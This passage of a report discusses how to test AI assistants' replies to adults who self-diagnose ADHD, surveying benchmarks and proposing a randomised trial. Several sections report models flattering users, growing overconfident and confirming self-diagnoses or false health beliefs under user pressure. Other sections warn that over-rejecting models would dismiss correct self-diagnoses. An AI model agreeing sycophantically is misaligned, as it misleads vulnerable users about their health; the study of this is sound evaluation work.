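Calibration is harder to judge because half the people in this test have ADHD, a far higher share than in most groups of users. Suppose the model gives 40 people a 30% probability of having ADHD, and 20 of them have it. The estimate looks too low, since the true share is 50%. But at the clinic, people without ADHD outnumber people with it by seven to one. Counting each person without ADHD seven times to match the clinic gives 20 out of 160, or 12.5%, and now the estimate looks too high. A developer therefore has to decide which group of users the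 percentages are for, tell the model, and weight the results to match.

### Grading the replies

Clinicians are well suited to grade the replies, but they often disagree. When psychiatrists and psychologists graded replies for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. With this much disagreement, a difference of a few points between assistants may mean little. A test should therefore have at least two clinicians grade each reply independently, without knowing whether the person had ADHD.

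A developer who wants to run the test on every new version will probably need a model to do most of the grading. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check a model's grading. At least three clinicians rated each of 151 conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, and the researchers combined the ratings into a consensus. The grading model, GPT-4o, matched the consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. This doesn't show that GPT-4o graded better than a clinician, because a consensus contains fewer chance errors than one person's ratings. A fairer comparison would measure how often a single clinician matches a consensus of the others.

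Testers should especially check whether a judge catches gently worded agreement with a self-diagnosis. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) warns that supportive language can hide harmful agreement, and that model judges can miss it too. Most users would take "Many people with ADHD feel exactly like you" as confirmation that they have ADHD, even though it doesn't say so.

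### A test of self-diagnosed ADHD

Qin and colleagues seem to have published the only test that directly scores how an assistant handles self-diagnosis. They wrote 24 scenarios about adults who suspected they had ADHD. Eight described a history that fitted ADHD, eight gave too little evidence, and eight were better explained by something else, such as lack of sleep. They turned each scenario into two five-message conversations with the same opening. In one, the user added relevant facts. In the other, the user reported a positive online screening result, recognised themselves in ADHD content, grew more certain and finally asked for confirmation.

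The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao in summer 2026 and collected 1,440 replies. Two trained raters judged whether each reply was more certain than the evidence allowed. When only the user's conviction grew, the share of overconfident replies rose from 9.7% after the first message to 38.2% after the fifth. Much of that rise came before the user asked for confirmation, since the share was 29.2% after the fourth message. When the user added facts, the share rose from 9.0% to 11.8%.

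The study also tested whether the models responded to evidence, so a model that rejected ADHD every time would not have looked perfect. When the user added facts, ChatGPT's answers moved in the right direction in 87.5% of conversations and Doubao's in 72.9%.

The user's conviction may not explain the whole effect. By the last message, the conversations with growing conviction mentioned ADHD about six times and averaged 106 words, compared with about one mention and 67 words in the others. The researchers also started a new chat for each message and left out the model's earlier replies, so it couldn't build on its own agreement as it might in a real conversation.

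The scenarios were invented, so no real assessment showed who had ADHD, and the study can't measure calibration. Nearly all the openings also seem to mention ADHD, so there is no version without the label for comparison. Some results are also hard to reconcile. After the last message, the models reportedly confirmed ADHD without enough evidence in 33.3% of replies but handled the request for confirmation appropriately in about 83%.

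### What other tests leave out

Some tests include only users who are wrong. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 conversations in which a user argues for a false or unsafe health belief. On average, the models agreed with the belief in 5.9% of replies to the first message and 75.7% of replies to the fifth. This is strong evidence that a good first answer can be misleading about how a model will answer later. But a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything a user believed, including a correct self-diagnosis.

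*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested six models, all now old, on 1,273 medical exam questions, with a simulated patient favouring a wrong answer to each. The models' accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points. More than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief, which the researchers take as a sign of conformity. However, each question had three wrong answers, so a third of random errors would match. The researchers also chose the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's belief, so ordinary mistakes would probably match even more often. To separate these from conformity, they would need to subtract how often the models chose that answer without hearing the belief, as label shift does.

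HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, covers a much wider range of questions. Doctors wrote criteria for grading the reply to each conversation. For *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected the 610 conversations about mental health, of which 36 were mainly about ADHD. The best of 20 models scored 0.627 out of 1. In three model families, the newest model scored slightly lower than the one before it, so developers can't assume that an upgrade will improve these conversations. The benchmark doesn't compare the same account with and without a label, so it can't measure label shift. A successor, HealthBench Professional, is even less relevant to self-diagnosis because its 525 tasks are based on clinicians' own conversations with a chatbot (*MDIA*, 2026).

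*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on eight aspects of trustworthiness in mental health, including diagnosis and resistance to sycophancy, but measured these two separately. A model could estimate the severity of depression well in one test and resist flattery in another, yet still change a diagnosis because the user claims to have a particular condition.

### Developers' own results

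OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. It had no category for self-diagnosis, so a user who calmly but wrongly claims to have ADHD would not fall into any of the three. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 92% of the updated GPT-5's replies met the company's standards, according to automated grading, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

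In late 2025, Anthropic published its own results on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy, but it didn't report a test of self-diagnosis. The self-harm tests included dangerous and harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have done badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky single messages but in only 86% of longer conversations.

One of Anthropic's sycophancy tests could easily be adapted to self-diagnosis. Anthropic gave newer models real conversations in which an older Claude model might have been sycophantic, and checked whether they corrected course. Opus 4.5 did so appropriately 10% of the time and Haiku 4.5 37% of the time. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found that this could feel excessive to users. In the adapted test, each conversation would begin with several replies that had already accepted the user's self-diagnosis.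 The test would also need to include users who do have the condition, to show whether a model that pushes back more also dismisses more people who are right.

Researchers and journalists have also informally tested how assistants respond to self-diagnosis. Macao News (2025) describes a project in which King's College London, the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK and the Guardian played several characters in conversations with ChatGPT-5, including a man who believed he had ADHD. Role-play can uncover a bad reply, but playing one character isn't enough to tell how often such replies occur.

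### Why graded replies can't show whether users benefit

A grader sees the assistant's reply but not what the user does after reading it. One user may read "ADHD is possible, but poor sleep could explain this" and start going to bed earlier. Another may remember only "ADHD is possible". A third may keep asking other chatbots until one agrees that they have ADHD. The reply would get the same grade in all three cases. Flathers and colleagues caution that benchmark scores are not evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental health support.

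Records of real conversations don't solve this problem either. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) linked the chat histories of 766 people to their scores on a depression questionnaire. ChatGPT recommended a professional in 16.9% of the health exchanges checked for people with high scores and 16.0% for people with low scores. The study couldn't show whether using ChatGPT had changed anyone's symptoms. Its method included a category for self-diagnosis, so a developer could use a similar method to find real examples for a test, after checking the model's labels by hand.

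### A trial with real users

A trial would randomly assign people to different styles of answer and track their outcomes. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, which had more than 2,400 participants according to Powers Health's *Want a bootlicking yes man* (2026), are a partial precedent. But those participants discussed personal conflicts, and none had a later assessment to show who was right. Qin and colleagues say it is unknown whether a chatbot's agreement makes a self-diagnosis last longer or changes people's use of health care. Anyone planning a trial should first search the public registries for one already under way.

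The participants could be adults who believe they have ADHD but have never had an assessment. For six months, they would use one of two versions of the same assistant. One would acknowledge the difficulty and recommend an assessment. The other would also ask about the person's history, name other possible causes and offer practical help. A third group could use the standard assistant. A version told to confirm every self-diagnosis would be hard to justify.

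| Outcome | How to measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | The GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety questionnaire | At the start, then after one week, three months and six months |
| Certainty about the label | "How likely is it that you have ADHD, from 0 to 100?" | At the start, after the first conversation, after one week and just before the assessment |
| Contact with services | Participants' reports, checked against medical records with their permission | After three and six months |
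| Whether the person has ADHD | A full assessment by clinicians who don't know which version the person used | After six months |

The trial should assess every participant, including those who no longer want an assessment from their doctor. Suppose one version of the assistant persuaded most people with doubtful cases not to seek an assessment. If the researchers counted only the people who still sought one, a high share would have ADHD, and that version would seem to make people better at judging themselves. Since the waiting list may be longer than six months, the trial would probably have to pay for the assessments.

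Lower certainty is good only for people who are wrong, so the researchers should compare each person's certainty with the result. One way is to write the person's certainty that they have ADHD as a number from 0 to 1, then calculate their error by subtracting that number from 1 if they have ADHD, or from 0 if they don't, and squaring the difference. If someone without ADHD goes from 90% sure to 60%, their error falls from 0.81 to 0.36. If someone with ADHD does the same, their error rises from 0.01 to 0.16. The better version is the one with the lower average error, but the researchers should also report the two groups separately, in case that version helps one group and harms the other.

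The trial would have to be large to detect a change in help-seeking. In DISCOVER, the share of people who sought professional help differed by only 5.5 percentage points between those who got feedback and those who didn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, a trial would need nearly 1,300 people in each group, before allowing for dropouts. About 400 per group would be enough to detect a difference in anxiety as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. A sensible first trial would therefore focus on certainty and anxiety, and treat any result on contact with services as preliminary.

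The trial would also need safeguards. Participants should know that they may get different styles of answer, that none of them is a diagnosis, and that they can leave without losing their place on a waiting list. The researchers should screen for suicidal thoughts and signs of mania at the start and again after a month, because there were signs of possible harm at that point in DISCOVER. A clinician should be available throughout, and an independent committee should be able to stop the trial under rules agreed in advance. The conversations should be protected as health records. A first trial should probably leave out teenagers, who would need their own safeguards and a different kind of assessment.
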